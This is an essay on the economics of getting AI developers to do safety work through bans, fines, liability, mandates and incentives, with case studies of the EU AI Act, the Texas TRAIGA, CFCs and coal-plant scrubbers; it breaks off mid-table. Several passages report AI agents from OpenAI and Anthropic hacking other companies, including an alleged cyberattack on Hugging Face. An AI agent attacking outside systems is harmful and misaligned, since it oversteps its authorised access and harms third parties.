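# Prohibitions, Mandates and Rewards: How Law Can Get AI Developers to Do Safety Work

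## Which safety work the market pays for, and which it does not

AI developers are companies that train AI models and offer or release them. Their safety work consists of research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to reduce the harm an AI system may cause. They do some of this work because customers want it, some because their staff believe in it, and some because a law requires it. How much they do depends largely on what it costs them and what they get back, and law can change both.

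A prohibition forbids a harmful act or product and punishes violations, but does not order any safety work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans AI entirely in certain areas of use. A mandate orders a developer to do something. The same Act, for instance, requires documentation and testing of generative models. A positive incentive is any benefit that a government gives for safety work or safe results. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a United States tax credit for companies that research AI safety.

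Europe has had few positive incentives of this kind. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) divide the possible policies into banning, taxing and rewarding in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW. They count product liability (the duty to pay for damage a product does) as a sort of tax. They found plenty of the first two in EU law, but the EU's funding programmes rewarded companies for building and adopting AI in general, and hardly at all for making it safe.

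Whether that gap matters depends on how much safety work developers would do anyway. Economists compare the private return on a piece of work, which is what the company paying for it gains, with the social return, which is what everybody gains, including that company. The difference is the spillover, the benefit that goes to rivals or the public. Research of all kinds tends to have large spillovers. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) explains that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible but do not collect the profit from them. They also bear a fixed cost that imitators avoid, since copying an invention is easier than making it.

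### What customers pay for

Some safety work has a high private return. The clearest case is work on hallucinations, the fabricated claims that models present as fact. A business whose chatbot invents a company policy angers customers and may be sued, so it will look for a better chatbot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that unreliability is holding back the use of AI in high-stakes work such as core banking, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Buyers can also compare models, because hallucination benchmarks are public and reviewers report which models produce bad code. Developers have a similar incentive to prevent offensive outputs, because press coverage of them can drive customers away.

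Trout works for an AI insurance company and wants governments to make insurance against catastrophes compulsory, but he doesn't think the market fails everywhere. He expects fierce competition to produce a good deal of safety work, without any help, to prevent frequent accidents that annoy paying customers.

The market gives developers little reason to test for rare catastrophes. If a developer tests for six months whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, a firm choosing between two coding assistants will notice no benefit. The firm is unlikely to be the victim of such a weapon, and it can't easily tell a thorough test from a poor one. Trout adds that young companies under pressure to raise revenue find it hard to spend money on a danger that may not appear for years. He cites press reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or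 run them only after release.

The market pays for only some alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Developers have put great effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and this has made their products both better and safer. Many experts doubt that refining such methods will be enough for much more capable systems, and some want designs that engineers can mathematically prove safe. Those designs would require scientific breakthroughs, and a company could pay for ten years of work on them and have nothing to sell at the end.

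Of all safety work, customers pay least for a developer to publish its own failures. The developer gets the bad press, while its rivals get a free warning. Trout also notes that customers often judge the whole industry more readily than one firm's product, so a careless developer can benefit from the reputation of careful ones.

Even developers that give outsiders access to internal data keep much of it from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusual access to the company's internal data. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This could be commercial secrecy or a safety measure, and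 may well be both. In either case, outside researchers cannot check or build on the redacted evidence.

### Two reasons for the shortfall

Two different things keep the private return on such work low, and people often run them together.

One reason the market does not pay for some safety work is that the harm falls on outsiders. Rehse, Valet and Walter argue that developers capture much of the value of a more capable model but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails. The rest falls on people who never bought the product, such as victims of a cyberattack or a public exposed to mass disinformation. In the most extreme cases, no developer could pay for the damage, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic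 or existential risks to humanity."

Rivals can also copy the findings. Arbel calls this the "appropriability problem". A firm pays to develop a safety breakthrough, and once it shares the result, competitors can use it for free. Trout thinks AI safety research is especially exposed to this problem because it produces mostly intangible things like algorithms, which economists consistently find have larger spillovers than other assets. He also stresses how young the field is. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, hardly existed as a serious discipline before 2020, and tests for dangerous capabilities are newer still. In a field this young, much of the work is basic research that others will build on.

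A law that deals with only one of the two problems can leave a good part of the shortfall in place. If courts made every developer pay in full for the harm its models did, a developer would value research that made its own models safer, but it would still ignore the harm that the same research could prevent at other companies. If instead a perfect patent system let the developer charge rivals for its findings, the rivals would have little reason to buy them, because the harm their models do would still fall on other people.

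### A $10 million study

Suppose a developer could pay $10 million for a study of how to detect a rare but dangerous behaviour in AI models. The study would bring the developer $4 million in benefits, through a slightly better product, good publicity and easier hiring. It would bring others $50 million in benefits, partly because rivals would copy the method and partly because people would escape harm.

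| | Developer alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $4 million | $54 million |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | –$6 million | +$44 million |

The study would make society $44 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off, so the developer spends the money on something else. This can happen without anyone being reckless or ill-intentioned.

Much of the cost of safety research comes from giving up other uses of compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two, so either customers get worse service now or better models arrive later than planned. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full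 speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on guesses about how quickly safety research produces results, and nobody has good data on that. But regardless of those guesses, the developer gives up sales, and most of the gain in safety goes to other people.

A ban on causing harm might not get the study done. The developer responds to the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished. Say the fine is $100 million and the study would lower the developer's chance of paying it from 3% to 2%. The study would then save the developer $1 million in expected fines, which raises its private return from $4 million to $5 million, still less than the $10 million the study costs.

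The study would pay for itself only if the ban were worth at least $6 million to the developer. That can happen if the developer's own models would otherwise do a lot of harm and the authorities reliably catch it. But much of the $50 million comes from rivals' models becoming safer, and a duty not to cause harm gives the developer no reason to care about that share, however large the fine.

### What developers spend

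The best-known evidence that such work is underfunded comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date to this work over four years. OpenAI also planned to share the results widely and considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of the job, so it was promising to pay for benefits that would spill over to others.

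Less than a year later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or next to nothing for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

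Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. Office politics is a rival explanation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his later absence left the team without anyone senior enough to fight for its compute. That probably mattered, but a team whose work earned money would have had less need of a senior advocate. After the team was broken up, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models then in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That moved the effort closer to the product, where the private return is.

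The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. At that rate, 5% of the 2023 level is about 0.2% of the level three years later. The true share would be somewhat higher if the compute OpenAI had "secured" included chips still on order.

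Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a newer estimate. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure is self-reported and covers one week at one company. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes, so the share of compute may understate the effort, such as the time researchers spend thinking about how a test could fail.

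Six percent may not be a small sum, either. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers, so the 6% applies only to the part spent on research and development. If that part was a third (a guess, for scale), safety work used about $200 million of compute in three months. Developers with budgets this large can afford many $10 million studies. Arbel makes the same point about drug companies, which had the money to work on rare diseases but chose to spend the next dollar elsewhere.

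None of these figures shows how much safety work would be enough, and there is little evidence on that beyond expert opinion. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% thought the field should give safety research more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout reasonably takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research, but the respondents were giving their views on priorities, and few of them are likely to have seen a developer's budget.

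### The case that safety sells

Others argue that companies can make good money from safety. Their favourite example is the seat belt, but its history offers evidence for both sides. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign that Robert McNamara, then a Ford executive, had championed. The campaign gave Ford no edge over its competitors. Arbel repeats the complaint that people attribute to Henry Ford II, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other carmakers use the design. By the logic of the $10 million study, that was a mistake. Yet Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world, with a reputation for safety, and by its own count seat belts have saved more than a million lives.

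Volvo's success shows that a company can give a safety invention away and still profit from the reputation. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because a seat belt protects the car's buyer, who can see it, while research on rare catastrophes mostly protects strangers, and hardly any customer can judge its quality. Even with a free design and a famous example, the American car industry did not readily follow Volvo. Federal law required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo's decision, and the three-point belt took decades to become universal.

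AI developers compete on their reputation for safety. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic fight for safety crown* (2026) describes both companies, ahead of their stock market listings, trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading Wall Street that they are growing fast. Developers also have motives other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Such a company might pay for the $10 million study and accept the loss, but it would find this harder to do repeatedly while racing rivals that don't fund such studies.

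Bryan and Teodoridis offer a better argument for leaving things to the market. Developers competing to build the best coding assistant may make AI more controllable as a by-product, because programmers want a tool that does what they ask. Writing in 2024, they also saw growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, a rule that limited the size of models could block the research that would make them safe. If they are right about a given piece of safety work, its private return is higher than it looks and developers will do it unprompted. But it is hard to tell which work that is. Arbel points out that safety benchmark scores closely track a model's general ability. That could mean that safety improves with capability, or that the benchmarks mostly measure capability.

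## How a ban changes a developer's decision

A ban influences a company through the threat of punishment. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a developer a gain *g*. The authorities catch and punish it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *f*. With probability 1 − *p* the developer keeps the whole gain, and with probability *p* it keeps the gain but pays the penalty. On average it ends up with:

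(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*g* − *f*) = *g* − *p* × *f*

A developer that obeys the rule gains nothing and pays nothing. If it cares only about money, it will therefore obey when the expected penalty, *p* × *f*, is larger than the gain from breaking the rule, *g*. If leaving out a safeguard saves $20 million and the fine is $100 million, the developer will keep the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%.

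The economist Gary Becker built a general theory of law enforcement on this reasoning in a 1968 essay, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He thought offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. He did not assume that people calculate perfectly, and the theory probably suits companies better than individuals, because companies employ people to work out what a decision will cost.

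Companies also obey some rules that they could profitably break, because their managers believe in them or fear bad publicity. Customers lost to bad publicity can count as part of the penalty, but managers' belief in a rule is harder to fit into the formula.

Developers usually decide how careful to be, and few decide outright to break a safety rule. More care makes a violation less likely, so they weigh the cost of each precaution against the expected penalties it would avoid, as with the $10 million study.

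### The limits of fines

According to the formula, a small chance of a large fine deters as well as a large chance of a small one. The first costs the public less, because catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted so few offenders and punished them so harshly.

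Many judges believe that the chance of conviction deters crime more than the severity of the sentence does. In Becker's model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. The early studies he cites, of seven serious crimes across US states, usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. But the studies covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, and company directors may see risk differently.

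Low detection rates are a serious problem for AI safety rules, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer skipped a test. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. In the example above, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance of punishment were 2%, and $10 billion if it were 0.2%.

Most laws cap their fines well below such sums. With a cap of $50 million, the developer in the example would break the rule unless the chance of punishment were above 40%. If it could save more than $50 million, it would break the rule even if punishment were certain.

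One good reason to cap fines is that authorities make mistakes. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that when companies can also leave the market, a higher penalty can reduce the number that comply. In the paper's example, converted to dollars, an inspector visits every company, gets one case in four wrong, and fines supposed violators $1 million. Complying costs some companies nothing and others up to $1 million. Companies that earn $1.5 million from the activity all stay, and half of them comply. Among companies that earn only $500,000, a quarter stay and comply, and the rest leave.

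If the fine doubles to $2 million, all the high earners comply. But all the low earners leave, including those that used to comply, because even a law-abiding company now expects to lose $500,000 to mistaken fines. If more than two-thirds of the companies are low earners, fewer companies comply in total than before. An AI developer can leave too, for example by keeping a product out of Europe. That is no loss if the product was dangerous, but a large fine for breaking a vague rule may also drive out careful developers.

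### Lawsuits after harm

Courts can also deter a developer by making it pay damages to the people it has harmed. The condition for obeying stays the same, except that damages replace the fine and the chance of losing a lawsuit replaces the chance of punishment. Since damages rise with the harm, the legislature doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance. Victims also have a good reason to look for the culprit, since they receive the damages.

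A company pays whenever it causes harm under strict liability, but only if it took less care than the law requires under a negligence rule. If courts enforced strict liability perfectly, a developer would spend another dollar on care whenever that prevented more than a dollar of expected harm to others.

To collect damages, victims have to notice the harm, trace it to a particular model and prove their case. If they manage this one time in four, the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. A lawsuit also has to wait until someone has been hurt, while an authority can punish a banned practice before then.

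### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

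The same applies to a developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model. In the invented example below, the model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion. The last three columns show the cost of testing plus the expected loss for society as a whole and for developers of two sizes under strict liability.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for a developer with $1 billion | Total for a developer with $500 million |
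|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Basic | $5 million | 0.4% | $45 million | $9 million | $7 million |
| Thorough | $25 million | 0.1% | $35 million | $26 million | $25.5 million |

Thorough testing is cheapest for society, but the developer with $1 billion prefers basic testing, and the one with $500 million does not test at all. This matches Shavell's general result that under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

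He also found that a negligence rule handles the problem better. Suppose the law requires thorough testing and the developer has $6 billion. Under strict liability, basic testing would cost it $29 million in total and thorough testing $31 million, so it would choose basic testing. Under the negligence rule, thorough testing frees it from liability, so it would choose thorough testing, which then costs only $25 million. The rule still fails for the two smaller developers in the table, and it requires a court to know what thorough testing is.

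The largest AI developers could pay the damages for all but extremely costly disasters. A much less costly disaster could bankrupt a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Fines have the same weakness as damages, since a bankrupt company can't pay either in full.

One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory liability insurance. A company required to insure against the full harm pays a premium that reflects the expected damage, so it should give up activities whose dangers outweigh their benefits. It would often not buy this insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid itself. For the person with $30,000, that part would be seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover.

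Insurance makes a company more careful if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and charge less for good ones. If the insurer can't, the company may become less careful than before, because someone else now pays for its accidents. Shavell (2005) came to the same view in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and warned that these requirements can shut out companies with few assets. The success of Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can tell good safety work from bad.

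In the 1986 article, Shavell also discusses making shareholders or parent companies pay, threatening managers with prison, and regulating safety directly. Direct regulation avoids the asset problem, since a company must take the precautions before it starts. But it works only if the regulator knows which precautions to order.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The best-known outright bans on AI are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The original list, which Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) summarises, has eight entries:

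- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or people in a weak social or economic position
- social scoring that leads to disproportionately bad treatment
- predicting crimes purely from a person's profile
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and education
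- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with some exceptions for the police

None of these entries concerns biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model, so Article 5 gives developers little reason to work on these dangers. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation in which most participating member states saw no need to change the list. One suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover that danger well enough, but flagged it for further monitoring.

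In July 2026 the EU added two bans through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which forbids AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened investigations into sexualised AI images, such as those made by Grok on the social network X.

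The new bans come close to ordering safety work. They cover systems built to make such images. They also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and watching for misuse. It ties adequacy to the state of the art, so a developer may have to do more as the industry's methods improve. People testing whether a system complies can rely on an exception where national law allows it.

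Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps the fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the cap is the lower of the two.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €30 million by leaving out safeguards against sexual images. It could be fined up to €1.4 billion. If it expected the maximum fine, it would obey if it thought the chance of punishment was just over 2%. But the maximum is for the worst cases, and authorities must consider factors such as the damage, the company's gains and its cooperation. If the developer expected a fine of €140 million instead, the chance would have to exceed 21%.

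The calculation is very different for a start-up that runs a "nudification" app, with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €4 million. Its fine could not exceed €700,000, so it would make money even if the authorities fined it every year. To stop it, they would need to order the app closed or bring a criminal prosecution. The Act lets member states use measures other than fines, and the new bans leave room for criminal charges.

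Developers had little to fear from Article 5 during its first year and a half. Its bans have applied since February 2025, but according to the European Commission's report, the rules on enforcing them would apply only from August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, but a power to fine has little effect where no authority is in place to use it, and member states were still designating their enforcement authorities in May 2026.

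Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the work is split between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could considerably raise the chance of punishment because employees know about skipped tests that outsiders could not detect.

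No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a case from October. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 5 does not ban hacking, so any case would probably have to rest on the Act's other duties.

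### The Texas act

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bans systems meant to discriminate unlawfully, violate constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and they face limits on using biometric data to identify people.

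Whether a private developer has violated TRAIGA depends almost entirely on its intent. Evidence that a system treats one group worse than another does not by itself prove that the developer meant to discriminate. The bans on violating constitutional rights and producing abusive images apply only if the harm was the developer's sole intent. A careless developer whose chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide has probably not violated the act, because it did not intend that result. The ban therefore gives the developer no reason to pay for tests that would have revealed the danger. Other parts of TRAIGA do encourage safety work, by offering a defence to companies that discover their own violations and protecting those that follow a recognised risk framework.

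Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and he or she must give a company 60 days' notice before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix, it pays no penalty. Suppose a banned feature earns $1 million a month and the attorney general's notice arrives after six months. A company that removes the feature at the end of the notice period has earned about $8 million and owes no penalty. With better detection, the notice would arrive sooner, but the company would still keep what it had earned.

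The penalty for a violation that a company cannot cure is between $80,000 and $200,000. With a 10% chance of punishment, a single violation at the top rate carries an expected penalty of $20,000. If the company gains $5 million by breaking the law, obeying is cheaper only if it expects to commit more than 250 violations. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on whether courts count one violation per system, per user or per harmful output. Outsiders can't easily tell how often Texas has used these powers, because a company that cures a violation in time never appears in court.

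The most prominent state cases against an AI developer in 2026 rest on general law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users. California sued in November over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

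These allegations remain unproven, but it is easier for a state to show that harm was foreseeable than that the developer intended it. General law, though not written for AI, may therefore give developers more reason to do safety work than a ban that requires strict proof of intent.

### What an inspection adds

If too few violations are detected, the obvious answer is to send inspectors. It is hard to measure how much inspections help, because inspectors usually go where accidents have happened or workers have complained. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injuries may fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

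Researchers could get around this in California, because its safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They compared how the two groups changed over time, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the same title.

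Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspections reduced injuries by 9% and lowered the costs of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, by 26%. The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the companies' survival.

The 9% may understate the full effect of inspections, because the workplaces in the comparison group also faced the threat of one. It measures only what a visit adds to that threat, and leaves out any injuries that employers in both groups prevented because an inspector might come.

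This result also doesn't fit well with the simple condition for obeying a ban. If employers had already judged the risk of punishment correctly, a random visit should have changed little. The visit may have made them think another was more likely, or the inspector may have pointed out dangers they had overlooked, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. The drop in compensation costs suggests that some employers had been missing precautions that would have saved them money, although the cost of the precautions must be subtracted from that saving.

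AI regulators cannot easily copy the experiment. Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough to count across 818 workplaces, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and the worst disasters may be of a kind that has never happened before. Inspectors therefore have to look for missing precautions instead of counting accidents. Since August 2026 the EU has had the power to demand access to the most advanced models, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff. Even a much larger team would need a standard for deciding which precautions were missing, and a ban on causing harm does not by itself provide one.

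## When a ban is enough to produce new safety technology

Some bans have led companies to invent safer technology that no law had described, because they could profit from it. Regulators therefore don't always need to know which precautions are missing.

A ban works best at producing new safety technology when it prohibits a harmful ingredient but people still want the product that contains it. Say a refrigerator sells for $500 and holds $5 worth of coolant, and a chemical company could develop a safer coolant that costs $15. While the old coolant is legal, few refrigerator makers will pay three times as much to protect strangers. After a ban, a maker without a legal coolant loses a $500 sale, so it will pay the $15.

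The chemical company now has a reason to do the research. If it can patent the new coolant, its rivals can't simply copy it, so the ban and the patent together deal with both problems that usually keep the private return on safety work low. Economists call research prompted in this way induced innovation. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something companies need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. A ban has much the same effect as a very large price rise.

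### The Montreal Protocol

The coolant example is a simplified version of what happened to chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These chemicals were cheap, stable and neither poisonous nor flammable, and companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs might be destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

The United States soon banned CFCs in spray cans, which was easy because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed. Replacing them in refrigerators was much harder. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that some manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a law that would make anyone buy them. American industry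 had just blocked a proposal to freeze the other uses of CFCs.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a group of mostly rich countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. They also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so companies that complied had less reason to fear cheap competition from abroad. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Within a decade of the treaty, production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

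A common explanation is that the substitutes were ready before the diplomats met, in which case the treaty produced no new technology. Dugoua tested this by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 chemicals experts had seen as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with 28 chemicals from an American list of hazardous air pollutants, which had similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Before 1987, the numbers of patents and articles mentioning each group had followed similar trends.

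After the treaty, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison chemicals did, an increase of almost 400% on the pre-1987 average of 5.4. Articles rose even more steeply, by about 13 a year from an average of 2. The increase was clear by 1989 for patents and by 1990 for articles.

Dugoua got smaller figures with a different method, which treated the 14 substitutes as one group and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had matched it closely before the treaty. Patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%. The first method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes, so its figures could rise because more patents listed all the candidates, even if invention did not increase. The lower figures, which are still large, are probably safer to rely on.

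Neither method isolates the effect of signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, because the estimates cover everything that followed from it, including later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. A patent that mentions a substitute may also have little to do with replacing CFCs. The most cited of these patents include some for inhaled drugs that use a substitute as the propellant, though even these show companies adapting their products to the new chemicals.

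### Whether the ban acted alone

DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, was among the companies that had looked for substitutes before the treaty. But monthly patent counts rose gradually after the treaty was signed, with no early spike. Dugoua argues that if companies had finished the work in secret and waited for a law to make it valuable, they would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did. Also, 87% of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

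DuPont and another large producer, Allied, probably did have a head start. Within weeks of the signing, both applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily. Chemists had also known most of the molecules for decades, at least on paper. But they still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt existing machines to them. Companies abandoned their 1970s research when they no longer expected a ban, which arguably supports the case for the ban.

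The ban seems to have been enough to get the substitutes invented, but getting them used everywhere may also have taken money. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund through which richer countries would pay poorer ones to switch, which gave the poorer countries a strong reason to comply. The fund may also have enlarged the market for substitutes, but it can't explain why patents on them were already rising in 1989. About 97% of the patents on substitutes belonged to American, European and Japanese owners, whose countries paid into the fund, and Dugoua knew of no grants for research on the substitutes.

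The ban also gave chemists no reason to avoid harms it didn't cover. Some of the new coolants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

### Scrubbers for coal plants

CFC makers could sell a substitute because customers had a use for it. A scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke of a coal-fired power plant, does nothing for the plant's customers. The gas irritates lungs and causes acid rain, but most of the harm falls on people outside the power company, so the company has no reason to buy a scrubber unless the law limits its pollution.

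London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, and the US government began paying for research on sulphur dioxide in the 1950s. But *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year before 1970, when Congress ordered national air quality standards. After that, the number never fell below 76 a year through the end of the study period in the 1990s. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

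Taylor and colleagues compared the effects of regulation and public research money. In their broadest set of patents, the timing of new and expected laws accounted for 39% of the year-to-year variation, while public research spending accounted for 4%. In a smaller set they had checked for relevance, the laws accounted for 64% and the spending for almost nothing.

These percentages somewhat overstate the laws' effect, because the researchers had to decide how long inventors were likely to be responding to each one. Patents also leave out much of what public money achieved. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant, and Taylor and colleagues consider this facility key to the design now used around the world. The agency also paid for a conference where engineers from rival companies exchanged practical knowledge. Research money contributed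 a good deal to the technology, but companies put little effort of their own into it until the law created a market for it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a government may wait a long time if it pays for research and delays regulation until the results arrive.

### Why a fixed limit stops rewarding improvement

From the late 1970s, most new coal plants in the United States had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70%. In practice, these rules mandated scrubbers as well as banning excess pollution.

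A plant that would emit 100,000 tons of the gas a year without a scrubber would emit 10,000 tons with one that removed 90%. A scrubber that removed 95% would cut this to 5,000 tons, but the company would gain nothing from the improvement, because it already obeys the law. It might even be worse off, if the regulator saw what was possible and raised the requirement for the company's next plant.

In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% rule with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and they could sell any they didn't use. Permits sometimes sold for about $100 a ton. At that price, the better scrubber would earn the plant in the example $500,000 a year. If the better scrubber cost an extra $300,000 a year, a company would buy it under the permit system but not under the 90% rule.

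Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, examined 180 scrubbers that companies had installed. The table compares those built under the 90% rule with those from the 1990s that were not subject to it.

| Sulphur dioxide removed | Scrubbers under the 90% rule | Scrubbers from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 90% | 16 | 1 |
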